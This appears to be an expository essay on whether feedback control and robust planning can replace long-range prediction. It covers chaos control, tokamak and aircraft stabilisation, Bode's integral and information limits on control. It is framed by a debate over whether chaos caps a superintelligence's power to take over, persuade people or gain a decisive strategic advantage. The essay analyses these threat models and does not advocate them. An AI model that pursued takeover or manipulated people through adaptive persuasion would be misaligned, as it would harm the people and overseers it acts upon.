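# Feedback control and robust strategies as substitutes for long-range prediction

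## What is the claim that steering can replace prediction?

Feedback control means reaching a goal by repeatedly measuring the gap between how things are and how they should be, and acting to shrink it. A thermostat does this with a room's temperature and a helmsman does it with a ship's heading, and neither needs to know next month's weather. Engineers have a mathematical theory of such loops, and planners, investors and army officers have similar methods for settings where forecasts are poor.

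These methods now figure in an argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers hold that chaos limits how powerful such a system could be, because no mind can foresee the distant future. Their opponents answer that power never depended much on such foresight. They hold that people mostly get what they want by steering, which means acting, looking at the result and acting again.

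### The helmsman's vocabulary

The captain of a ship bound for a harbour two days away could work out every rudder angle in advance, along with the minute to apply it, and have the crew follow the list without looking up. This is open-loop control. Wind and current, which control engineers call disturbances, push the ship off its line, but the list doesn't change in response. A helmsman who watches the compass closes the loop, because each turn of the wheel depends on what he has just seen. He follows a policy, which is a rule that covers every situation, rather than a fixed sequence of actions like the captain's list. If the bow has drifted left, he turns right, and he turns harder the further it has drifted.

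A loaded ship responds slowly to the wheel. Lag is the time from a change in the world to the effect of the correction, including the time it takes to notice the drift, decide what to do and wait for the hull to turn. How much lag the helmsman can tolerate depends on the error growth rate, which is how fast a small deviation multiplies if nobody corrects it. Some hulls keep swinging further on their own once they start to turn. A deviation that starts at size d₀ and grows at rate λ reaches d₀·exp(λt) after time t. Chaos theorists call λ a Lyapunov exponent, and control engineers call it an unstable pole.

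The helmsman's planning horizon is how far ahead he looks when choosing his next action, such as to the next few waves or to a sandbank an hour away. His regret is how much worse he does than if he had made the best choice in hindsight, such as the extra hours he spends at sea because he didn't know every gust in advance. A helmsman without a forecast always has some regret, and much of the dispute is about whether it is large enough to matter.

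### Why chaos seems to cap intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present does not give even approximate knowledge of its future. They are answering Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and so could know the future as well as the past. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows exponentially, and there is always some to begin with, because instruments have finite precision and matter has thermal and quantum noise. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for about ten days, after which they are less accurate than a guess from historical averages for the same place.

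AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, works the argument out for an idealised game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, at least L apart, on a flat board without friction, and the player wants the ball to bounce between them for as long as possible. A ball that arrives off-centre by a distance b strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ. Suppose the aim is off by a tiny amount db:

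- The angle of impact is then off by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the outgoing direction by twice that.
- Over the distance L to the next disk, the error in position widens to at least 2L·dθ.
- Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by five. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after twelve bounces. That exceeds the radius of a disk, so a ball meant for the centre may miss the disk. Better equipment helps very little, because the number of predictable bounces rises only with the logarithm of the precision. A launcher a thousand times more accurate adds about four predictable bounces.

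The calculation is sound for a ball that nobody touches. Heninger and Johnson grant that many tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. They also grant that the statistics of a simple chaotic system often stay predictable when its exact path does not, though in messier systems the statistics can also shift unpredictably. More contentiously, they infer a limit on power from the limit on forecasting, writing that intelligence "becomes much less useful" without better predictions to plan on.

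### Does intelligence pay less over long horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman extend the worry from physics to companies and countries. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but they claim that its advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens. An elaborate model predicts better than a crude one over a few days, but further out neither does better than a rule of thumb, and extra skill doesn't help. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second would have much advantage. If they are right, an AI trying to take over would face people equipped with AI tools for every short-term job, and its skill at long-range strategy would not decide the outcome.

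Barak and Edelman's evidence includes cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees average 6.7 and mayors 6.2, compared with 7.4 for doctors and 7.0 for economists. They argue that if rapid information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations above the mean. This is weak evidence, because doctors average only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and by the same reasoning intelligence would matter little in medicine. Lawyers and judges average 6.8, barely more than the heads of large firms. Chief executives' average scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, which would be odd if decisions of wider scope rewarded intelligence less.

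AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) is sympathetic to the chaos argument but finds a different fault in Barak and Edelman's case. AI Impacts argues that chaos lowers the marginal benefit of more intelligence but does not have to lower the skill needed for the best possible performance, because finding good heuristics and knowing when to use them is hard. A trade-off between intelligence and some other asset, such as charisma, would explain the Swedish figures equally well. AI Impacts concludes that Barak and Edelman give reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and superintelligence, but not a gap near zero.

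*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) restates the sceptical position in general terms, arguing that many practical tasks carry irreducible uncertainty and that noisy data about chaotic processes yield limited insight, so computation alone is unlikely to confer anything near omniscience. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that people, unlike the weather, may change what they do because they expect a system to predict them, which helps make the forecast false. The paper argues that modelling their adaptation does not solve this problem, because wide deployment of capable AI creates new strategic situations that no historical data describe.

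### The reply from the pinball table

Real pinball players do not try to predict twelve bounces. AI Impacts acknowledges at the end of its calculation that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball on the flippers, then aiming at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. AI Impacts takes this as evidence of a ceiling, since players have to develop their skill where the world is more predictable. Commenters on the post disagreed, arguing that the player's goal is points and that the twelve-bounce limit does not show a ceiling on points, because how hard something is to predict is a separate question from how hard it is to control.

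The post's own numbers show the difference. Suppose the rules allowed a player to nudge the ball between disks, guided by a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a million times the width of an atom. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, the minimum factor, the error is half a millimetre after one bounce, 2.5 mm after two, 12.5 mm after three and more than 6 cm after four. A player who corrects only at every fourth bounce loses the ball, but one who corrects at every bounce never has to correct more than half a millimetre and can continue for as long as the camera and the hand keep working.

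One of the commenters generalised the point: speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention are substitutes, so that a very fast controller can get by with poor predictions and weak pushes. A rough inequality supports this and also qualifies it. If the controller knows the state to within d₀, and can undo a deviation no larger than U, then a lag of τ is tolerable only when d₀·exp(λτ) ≤ U, which means

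τ ≤ (1/λ)·ln(U/d₀).

A controller's precision, force and speed can substitute for one another, but at very unequal rates. Measuring ten times more precisely has the same small effect as pushing ten times harder. On the pinball table, either one lets the controller act less than a bounce and a half later. Where errors grow quickly, no ordinary amount of precision or force can make up for a slow controller.

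Persuasion is an example closer to the worries about AI. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. AI Impacts says the time scale of chaos in neurons is typically under a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon diverge from the original. This rules out one method of manipulation, rehearsing a conversation on the copy and then delivering the script that worked. But salesmen persuade people without such rehearsal, by watching the customer's face and changing their pitch in response.

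*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects to the form of the sceptical argument. If chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and chaotic systems cannot be predicted, then humans should not be able to plan much either, yet they do. This is a little unfair to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some abilities have low ceilings. The post's stronger point is that a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the exploitable regularity in the world, and that the chaotic parts can be neither avoided nor altered. Nobody has shown this, and any argument for it would also have to leave room for the human progress that most people expect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar point about theoretical limits in general. No superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, for example, but approximate methods can play extremely well with far less computation.

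Chess is also the favourite illustration of people who make this reply. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book warning that superintelligence would be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that a person playing against the engine Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can easily foresee who will win. The example favours the reply because Stockfish has error-free information about the entire board, a complete set of rules and always another turn. Few situations outside games offer all three.

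### Three claims under one name

"Steering" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The narrowest version of the claim is that a controller can hold a system near a target by repeatedly observing and adjusting it, even when the controller could not predict where the system would go if left alone. Nudging the ball is one example. Weather is another, according to AI Impacts. Cloud seeding gives partial control, but anyone who wanted to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily. The claim extends to stabilising chaotic systems, but it does not apply to a one-shot decision, where the result arrives after the last chance to respond.

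Another claim is that an agent can gather resources and options without knowing which future is coming, because money, energy, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a common view among those who fear a loss of control that most goals a superintelligence might pursue would require abundant material resources. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, participants tried to estimate how large that lead would have to be. One argued that a project need not outproduce the rest of the world, because a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.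 Paul Christiano replied that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still command only a modest fraction of world output after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

The capability needed to dominate the world also depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party has to stay safe from later attacks. Keeping a dominant position is therefore an ongoing control task.

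The remaining claim is about robust plans, which do acceptably well in many futures. A town that builds its sea wall above any plausible surge does not need to know the date of the storm. Such a plan can be entirely open loop, meaning that nobody observes the results and adjusts it, so the success of thermostats is not evidence for it. It requires a range of imagined futures that includes the real one, and an option that does tolerably well in all of them, which may not exist. The pinball professional relies on robustness as well as feedback, because the ramp shot returns the ball to the flippers even when the aim is slightly off.

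All of these claims still require some prediction. A helmsman has to know which way the ship will turn when he moves the wheel. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, that prediction also depends on steering, since a physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments and may find halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets. Steering might replace long-range forecasts, but it has other requirements. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, lists feedback, memory, actuators and persistent goals, and notes that Google Maps can predict a commute but cannot clear the traffic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, likewise argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems themselves.

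The reply to the chaos argument is incomplete without an account of what steering requires in place of a long forecast, how much of it is needed, and whether an AI system can get it.

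## Can a system that cannot be forecast be held on course?

Chaotic motion looks shapeless, but it contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. A system that happens to come near one of these orbits follows it for a while and then departs at an exponential rate, because all of them are unstable. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep a chaotic system on one of them with very small pushes. Their method goes as follows:

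1. Record the system for long enough to find some short periodic orbits, and choose the one that gives the best performance.
2. Measure how fast deviations from that orbit grow, and how the orbit shifts when some adjustable parameter, such as a voltage, changes slightly.
3. Leave the system alone until it wanders close to the orbit.
4. Change the parameter by an amount that depends on the latest deviation, so that the next state lands on the orbit or on a path that leads into it.
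5. Measure again and repeat.

This procedure requires forecasting no more than one step ahead. Waiting works in step 3 because a chaotic trajectory eventually passes close to every point in the region it wanders over.

### A population on a knife edge

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, a one-line model of a population that breeds and then runs short of food:

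xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ·(1 − xₙ)

Here xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the largest possible population, and r is a growth parameter that the controller can adjust slightly. Boccaletti and colleagues work through the case r = 3.8, and the same algebra applies at r = 3.9, where the population also jumps about chaotically. One value reproduces itself exactly, x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.744, and this fixed point is the simplest periodic orbit. If the population is a small distance δₙ from x*, and the controller changes r by Δrₙ, the next deviation is approximately

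δₙ₊₁ ≈ −1.9·δₙ + 0.19·Δrₙ.

Without control, each generation reverses the deviation and nearly doubles it. A population that starts 0.001 above x* is 0.007 below it after three generations, 0.045 above it after six and 0.36 below it after nine. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.001 is therefore useless after about ten generations, because multiplying 0.001 by 1.9 ten times gives about 0.6, more than half the range from 0 to 1.

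The controller sets Δrₙ to make the next deviation zero, which gives Δrₙ ≈ 10·δₙ. For a deviation of 0.001, it raises r from 3.9 to 3.91, and the next generation lands within 0.00001 of x*. The small remainder comes from the curvature of the map, which the approximation ignores.

As on the pinball table, taking a new reading at every step keeps errors from compounding. If the controller's reading of the population is off by 0.001, its correction leaves a deviation of about 0.0019, and the next correction is based on a new reading.

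Smaller pushes mean a longer wait before control can begin. If r may move by no more than 0.05, the controller can act only when the population is within 0.005 of x*. A trajectory that was spread evenly between 0 and 1 would enter that window about once in a hundred generations, and pushes a tenth as large would mean waiting ten times as long. In two dimensions the wait grows faster as the pushes shrink, because the state has to come close to the orbit in both directions. If deviations double at each step in one direction and shrink to a quarter in the other, the formula that Ott and colleagues derive gives a wait about eighteen times as long for pushes a tenth as large. Noise can also interrupt control, since an unusually large disturbance can throw the system out of the window, and then the waiting starts again.

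Even a controller that can work without a forecast benefits from seeing a few steps ahead, because it can spend less time waiting for the system to reach the desired state. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment in which small pushes drove a chaotic system quickly from an arbitrary starting state to a chosen one. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, such targeting can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude.

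Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be a great advantage. Small pushes can change a system with a stable rhythm only slightly, so any large improvement requires rebuilding it. A chaotic system has many different orbits, and the operator can switch between them by changing the pattern of pushes. This is true, but the method only stabilises orbits that the system already has, so it doesn't help an operator who wants some other behaviour.

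### Sixty-four hours of a swaying ribbon

William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano gave the first laboratory demonstration later in 1990. They used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a strip of metal whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a ribbon 100 mm long, 3 mm wide and 25 micrometres thick, with its lowest 35 mm clamped. A magnetic field that oscillated 0.85 times a second made the free part sway chaotically, and an optical sensor measured its position once per cycle.

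The experimenters had no equations for the ribbon, so they plotted 2,350 successive readings, each against the one before, and looked for points where the two were equal, which marked the simplest orbit. They estimated from the data how deviations from that orbit grew and how the orbit moved when they changed the steady part of the field. With perturbations of at most 9%, they kept the ribbon on that orbit for more than 200,000 cycles, or about 64 hours, which is further ahead than any forecast of its chaotic motion could reach. They also held it on an orbit that repeats every two cycles.

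The experiment had everything the method requires. The sensor gave a reading every cycle, and the calculation took about a thousandth of a cycle. The model was accurate near the orbit, the only place the experimenters used it. The magnet acted directly on the ribbon's stiffness. Any orbit was acceptable, so the experimenters could choose the easiest one.

Boccaletti and colleagues describe a laser whose output fluctuated at least as fast as a computer could calculate the correction. The experimenters therefore used a cruder rule, giving the pump current a series of kicks in proportion to the gap between the output and a reference level. Kicks of a few per cent worked when the chaos was weak. When it was strong, the output could still settle, but a later change in the pump's intensity destroyed the control, and the experimenters had to retune the rule.

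A chapter of Caltech lecture notes, also called *Controlling Chaos* (2000), explains that the system behaves almost linearly close to the chosen orbit, so standard engineering control theory applies and the chaos is of secondary importance. According to the notes, a single adjustable parameter is typically enough even when the system is unstable in several directions. The mathematics covers only small deviations from a known orbit, so it does not help when the system is far from any desired orbit.

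### Holding a plasma in place

The ribbon was a demonstration, but fusion researchers depend on feedback routinely. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Operators stretch the plasma vertically because a taller cross-section confines it better, but any vertical displacement then grows exponentially unless something pushes the plasma back. Although this growth comes from an unstable pole rather than chaos, the control problem is the same.

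In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a control loop that measures the plasma's height ten thousand times a second and resets the voltage on a coil. The machine's usual controller follows a simple formula based on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They replaced it with a neural network. They trained the network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) in a simulator built from data on earlier runs.

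The network took over for short periods in more than ten discharges (single runs of the machine), and the plasma stayed stable each time. One takeover lasted 200 milliseconds, long enough for 2,000 readings. In the seven discharges that Xing and colleagues chose for comparison, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm. The network was more sophisticated than the simple formula and used less coil voltage, but it held the plasma only about as close to its target. This fits the view that control in such a loop depends mostly on speed.

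Speed was not always enough. In a series of 251 earlier discharges on the same machine, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement accounted for 77% of the causes the operators identified. At JET, a much larger tokamak in England, the disruption rate fell over a decade from about 15% to below 4%. According to the survey Xing and colleagues cite, it fell because operating scenarios improved. Good control therefore includes choosing conditions in which the plasma is easier to hold.

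The controller also needs a model that tracks changes in the plasma. Xing and colleagues' simulator replaces its linear model every 10 milliseconds, because the plasma's response to the coils changes during the discharge. When they designed a conventional model-based controller for one discharge and tried it in simulation on another, it settled within 5 mm of the target only after they added a term that responds to accumulated error.

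Researchers on other machines are handing more tasks to learned controllers. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes a common software system for such controllers on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. One experiment that used it combined a predictor with a controller to deal with tearing modes, instabilities that break up the plasma's magnetic structure. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to magnetic control on the same machine. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experimental demonstration of shape control on MAST Upgrade, a tokamak in England.

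A more ambitious controller has so far been tested only in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to guide a simulated plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST from a small circle touching the wall to a tall shape that magnetic fields hold clear of the wall. The controller acted every millisecond for 1.2 seconds and was trained to consider mainly the effects of its actions within about 100 milliseconds. In 1,024 test scenarios, it reached this kind of shape in 86% and kept it to the end in 58%. At the highest target currents, only 28% lasted to the end. Adishchev and colleagues believe the scenarios where failures cluster may be infeasible for any controller without extra heating. A separate conventional controller handled vertical stability.

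These controllers regulate a few bulk quantities, such as the plasma's height, shape and current, rather than following every swirl in it. Physicists can ignore the rest because the machine works if those quantities stay in range, and because engineers have surrounded the plasma with sensors and coils to measure and control them.

### From the tokamak to the hurricane

The mathematician John von Neumann, who started a computer forecasting project at Princeton in 1946, hoped to control the weather as well as predict it. As the physicist Freeman Dyson later recalled the plan, meteorologists would predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and control the unstable ones, where a small push at the right moment has a large effect. The idea resembles that of Ott and colleagues, but von Neumann had neither a good model of the unstable processes nor a practical way to push them.

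In Project Stormfury, which the US government ran from 1962 to 1983, aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to freeze supercooled water (water that is still liquid below its freezing point). The scientists expected the released heat to disturb the ring of storms around the eye and weaken the strongest winds. After one seeding of Hurricane Debbie in 1969, the winds fell by about 30%. Later observations showed that hurricanes contain little supercooled water and that unseeded ones often go through the same changes, so the project never established that seeding had any effect. Ditto, Rauseo and Spano could nudge their ribbon repeatedly and observe the results, but the Stormfury scientists had only a handful of suitable storms, no two alike, which was too few to determine what seeding did.

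Very simple fluid flows are easier to control. Boccaletti and colleagues describe an experiment by Singer and Bau with a vertical ring of fluid that was hot at the bottom and cold at the top. The circulating fluid reversed direction at irregular intervals. A controller suppressed these chaotic reversals by adjusting the heater in proportion to a temperature difference across the ring. The fluid's motion approximately follows three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a toy model of convection. But the fluid in the ring can move in only a few ways, and in 2000 Boccaletti and colleagues still called the control of patterns that extend across space an open question.

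Current research on weather control also began with Lorenz's equations. In 2022 Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced the control simulation experiment, in which one computer run represents nature. A second program receives only imperfect observations of that run, makes forecasts from them, and chooses small pushes to apply to it. The trajectory of Lorenz's model circles in one of two wings, which are like the two directions of flow in the ring, and the aim is to keep it in one wing.

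In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), the program runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, and pushes the system if even one forecast crosses into the other wing. It can therefore respond to a possible crossing without predicting whether the crossing will happen. This is still a lot of forecasting compared with the ribbon. The paper tests forecasts of 10 to 300 time steps and compares its method for calculating the pushes with Miyoshi and Sun's.

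Several groups have since worked with harder toy models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) tried to prevent extreme events in another Lorenz model, a ring of linked variables, and *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) looks for ways to find the pushes in the same model with less computation. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) adds seasons and random noise to a third Lorenz model. It compares two warning signs for when to act, the local error growth rate and a statistical estimate of whether the system is about to switch regime.

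*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of cyclone modification did not try to exploit the atmosphere's sensitivity, and that experiments that assume a perfect model do not reliably find small pushes that exploit it. All of this work was done in computer simulations, so it shows at most that small pushes could steer the weather if someone could deliver them.

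A real attempt to control the weather would start with some advantages. Satellites and weather stations already observe the atmosphere continually, and short-range forecasts are useful. The target is also flexible, since protecting a coastal city from a hurricane only requires that the storm miss it. The weakest part is the actuator. A program can adjust Lorenz's model by adding a small number to a variable, but adjusting the atmosphere means putting heat or moisture in the right place at the right time, and the main candidate for doing that is still cloud seeding.

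## How fast and how well informed must correction be?

The controller on the EXL-50U tokamak had to act very quickly to hold the plasma. Control engineers can often work out how fast a controller must be without designing one, because they have proved limits on what any controller could do with a given delay or supply of information. A superintelligent controller would face such limits too, although some of the proofs assume a simpler kind of controller.

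### Balancing a stick

A short stick is harder to balance upright on the palm than a long one, because it falls faster. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, treat the stick as a weight at height l above a hand that moves from side to side. If the stick is much lighter than the arm, a small tilt grows at the rate

p = √(g/l),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². The full formula multiplies g by (M + m)/M, where M is the mass of the arm and m that of the stick, but with a 3.25 kg arm and a 0.1 kg stick this changes p by less than 2%. The rate is 3.1 per second for a weight 1 m up and 9.9 per second for one 10 cm up.

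People always misjudge the stick's position slightly. If the misjudgement wobbles at some frequency, the stick wobbles at that frequency too, and the complementary sensitivity function T gives the size of the stick's wobble relative to the misjudgement. Leong and Doyle prove that, with a lag of τ between seeing and moving, there is always some frequency at which

|T| ≥ exp(pτ).

The proof relies on the fact that T must equal exactly 1 at the growth rate p for every controller that keeps the stick up. The delay contributes a factor of exp(−pτ) to T there, so the remaining factor must equal exp(pτ). By a theorem of complex analysis, that remaining factor is at least this large in magnitude at some real frequency. A pure delay shifts a wobble in time without shrinking it, so the magnitude of T is also at least exp(pτ) at that frequency.

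This proof assumes a controller that follows a fixed rule and responds in proportion to its inputs. But with any controller, the unstable part of the motion after an unexpected gust grows by the same factor before any response takes effect.

The minimum peak of |T| for three heights and three lags is as follows:

| Height of the weight | Lag 0.02 s | Lag 0.2 s | Lag 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
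| 50 cm | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 10 cm | 1.2 | 7.2 | 20 |

Leong and Doyle take 0.3 s as a typical lag for a person and think 0.2 s is probably unrealistically fast, so the minimums in the middle column are probably too low. The minimums are also too low for a real stick, which has weight all along its length and so falls like a weight two-thirds of the way up. For a real 10 cm stick, the minimum is about 11 at a lag of 0.2 s and 38 at 0.3 s.

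The 0.02 s column corresponds to a camera that takes fifty pictures a second, an example from Åström's *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020). He calculates that a machine with such a camera could robustly balance a weight only 4 cm above the pivot. If its motors added little delay, it could balance a 10 cm stick more easily than a person balances a metre stick, even if faster reactions were its only advantage. Åström's rule for robust balancing is that pτ should stay below 0.33. With Leong and Doyle's lag of 0.3 s, the rule would require a weight 8 m up, so it must describe balancing with a comfortable margin rather than the limit of what people can do.

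Where the person looks also matters. Someone who watches a point below the weight, and can't see the rest of the stick, sometimes sees that point stay still while the stick moves. In Leong and Doyle's formula, watching a light stick at half the height of the weight multiplies the minimum by a further 5.8. With a lag of 0.2 s, the minimum for a weight one metre up is then about 11, which is worse than for a weight 10 cm up watched at the top. Readers can test this with an extendable pointer and a cap pulled low enough to hide the tip.

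### Where the suppressed disturbances go

Feedback can reduce the effect of a disturbance or amplify it. A controller has time to counteract a slow disturbance, but a faster one may have reversed by the time the correction arrives, in which case the correction adds to it. The sensitivity function S gives, at each frequency, the size of a disturbance's effect with the controller on divided by its size with the controller off. The controller reduces the effect where S is below 1 and amplifies it where S is above 1.

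Hendrik Bode, an engineer who studied feedback amplifiers, found that the good and the harm obey a strict accounting rule. In its modern form,

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π·Σ Re(pₖ),

where ω is frequency in radians per second and the pₖ are the unstable poles of the controller and the controlled system together. The formula applies to linear systems with one input and one output whose rules do not change over time. The closed loop has to be stable, and the loop's response has to fall off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. If nothing in the loop is unstable, the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification, on a logarithmic scale, at others. If something is unstable, there has to be more amplification than suppression.

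Suppose a controller cuts every disturbance below 1 rad/s (about one cycle every six seconds) to a tenth, and spreads the resulting amplification evenly from 1 to 11 rad/s. The suppression contributes ln(0.1) = −2.3 to the integral. In a stable system, the controller has to make up 2.3 over 10 rad/s, so it amplifies disturbances in that range by a factor of exp(0.23), or about 1.3. For the metre-high weight, the right-hand side is 3.13π = 9.8, so the controller has to make up 2.3 + 9.8 = 12.1 over the same range, and the amplification rises to exp(1.21), or about 3.4.

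In *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture to control engineers, Stein (1989) explained why a designer can't make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over very high frequencies. Real hardware follows its design only up to a certain frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, and the amplification has to fit below it. In the printed version, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never gets rid of any.

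### The X-29

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so if the nose rose slightly, the extra lift pushed it up further. The designers accepted this instability because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speeds. The instability was much worse at some subsonic speeds, with a pole of about 6 rad/s, which means an uncorrected deviation doubled roughly every 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aircraft by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

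He put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and wanted good performance up to 3 rad/s. Bode's integral then gives the smallest possible peak of S:

exp[(6π + 3)/40] ≈ 1.7.

Military specifications required a phase margin of 45 degrees, so the loop had to tolerate an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle at the frequency where its gain falls to 1. Several teams using advanced design software all failed to meet this requirement, and they argued for years over who was doing something wrong. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. Stein complains that a short calculation at the start would have shown the problem.

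Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, checked this account at NASA with detailed models of the aircraft. He confirmed the limit of 40 rad/s but traced it mainly to the actuators and the control law, whereas Stein had attributed it to the bending of the airframe and the computer's sampling rate. In one model, the basic loop had an available bandwidth of about 25 rad/s, which fell to 16 when he included the pitch-rate sensor and the filters. Adding lead compensation, which makes the controller respond to how fast the error is changing, raised it to 40. The integral was 9.5872 in all three cases, π times the unstable pole. The better control law therefore gave the designers more bandwidth over which to spread the amplification, but it didn't reduce the total.

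A given peak of S guarantees a minimum phase margin but does not set a maximum, so Åström overstates the case when he goes further than Stein and says a simple calculation shows that 45 degrees was impossible. One of Grauer's models, for flight at Mach 0.7, has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of exactly 45 degrees. Still, the margin was only about 35 degrees in the least stable conditions Grauer modelled, so Stein was right that the design was marginal. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to replace detailed analysis.

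Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and the ratio for the X-29 was less than seven. A slower instability does not help if the hardware is also slower. NASA's X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to flex at about half the frequency, and Grauer found that it was not much easier to control.

Even a fast controller fails if a deviation grows too large for its actuators to reverse. If the actuator can move the state no faster than F, and a deviation x grows at the rate p·x, then a deviation larger than F/p keeps growing even at full force. Limited actuators can therefore stabilize an unstable system only within some region. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, small commands worked, but once a command was large enough for the control surfaces to reach their maximum speed, a slightly larger one made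 the aircraft diverge. Stein cites press reports that blamed the same kind of limit for the crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter in 1989.

The controller must also work without interruption. Stein writes that if the controller fails on an unstable aircraft, "you eject or you die". The X-29, one such aircraft, carried three digital control channels and three analogue backups.

### Counting bits

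A controller also needs enough information about the current state. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a system in which a deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, a random disturbance adds to it, and the controller subtracts a correction. The sensor can send only one of *M* messages per step.

The case where no disturbance exceeds B is easy to work through. Suppose the controller knows that the deviation lies between −C and C. The sensor divides this range into M equal parts and reports which part contains the deviation, and the controller corrects as if the deviation were in the middle of that part. The remaining error is at most C/M. It then grows by the factor a, and the disturbance adds up to B, so the new limit is

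C′ = (a/M)·C + B.

If M is larger than a, the limit on the deviation settles at B/(1 − a/M). Otherwise it grows without end. For fivefold growth, as on the pinball table, at least six messages are needed to keep the deviation bounded, and with six the limit is 6B. With a hundred messages it is about 1.05B, but no number of messages brings it below B, because the latest disturbance arrives after the correction.

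If the number of messages may vary from step to step, the requirement is an average of log₂a bits per step, or about 2.3 bits per bounce for fivefold growth. The general result, the data-rate theorem, adds up the requirements of all the unstable directions:

bits per step > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the λᵢ are the growth factors larger than 1. Two directions with fivefold growth need about 4.6 bits, and a thousand need about 2,300. In the population model, where deviations from the fixed point multiply by 1.9, a controller close enough to the fixed point needs to learn only whether the population is too high or too low.

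Rare, very large disturbances require a sensor range that can change. If the range is fixed, one of these disturbances will eventually push the state far outside it, and the system won't recover. Kostina and colleagues' scheme for growth factors below 2 uses one bit per step. The bit usually indicates which side of the target the state is on, but at scheduled checks it indicates whether the state is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds the state, then narrows the range again.

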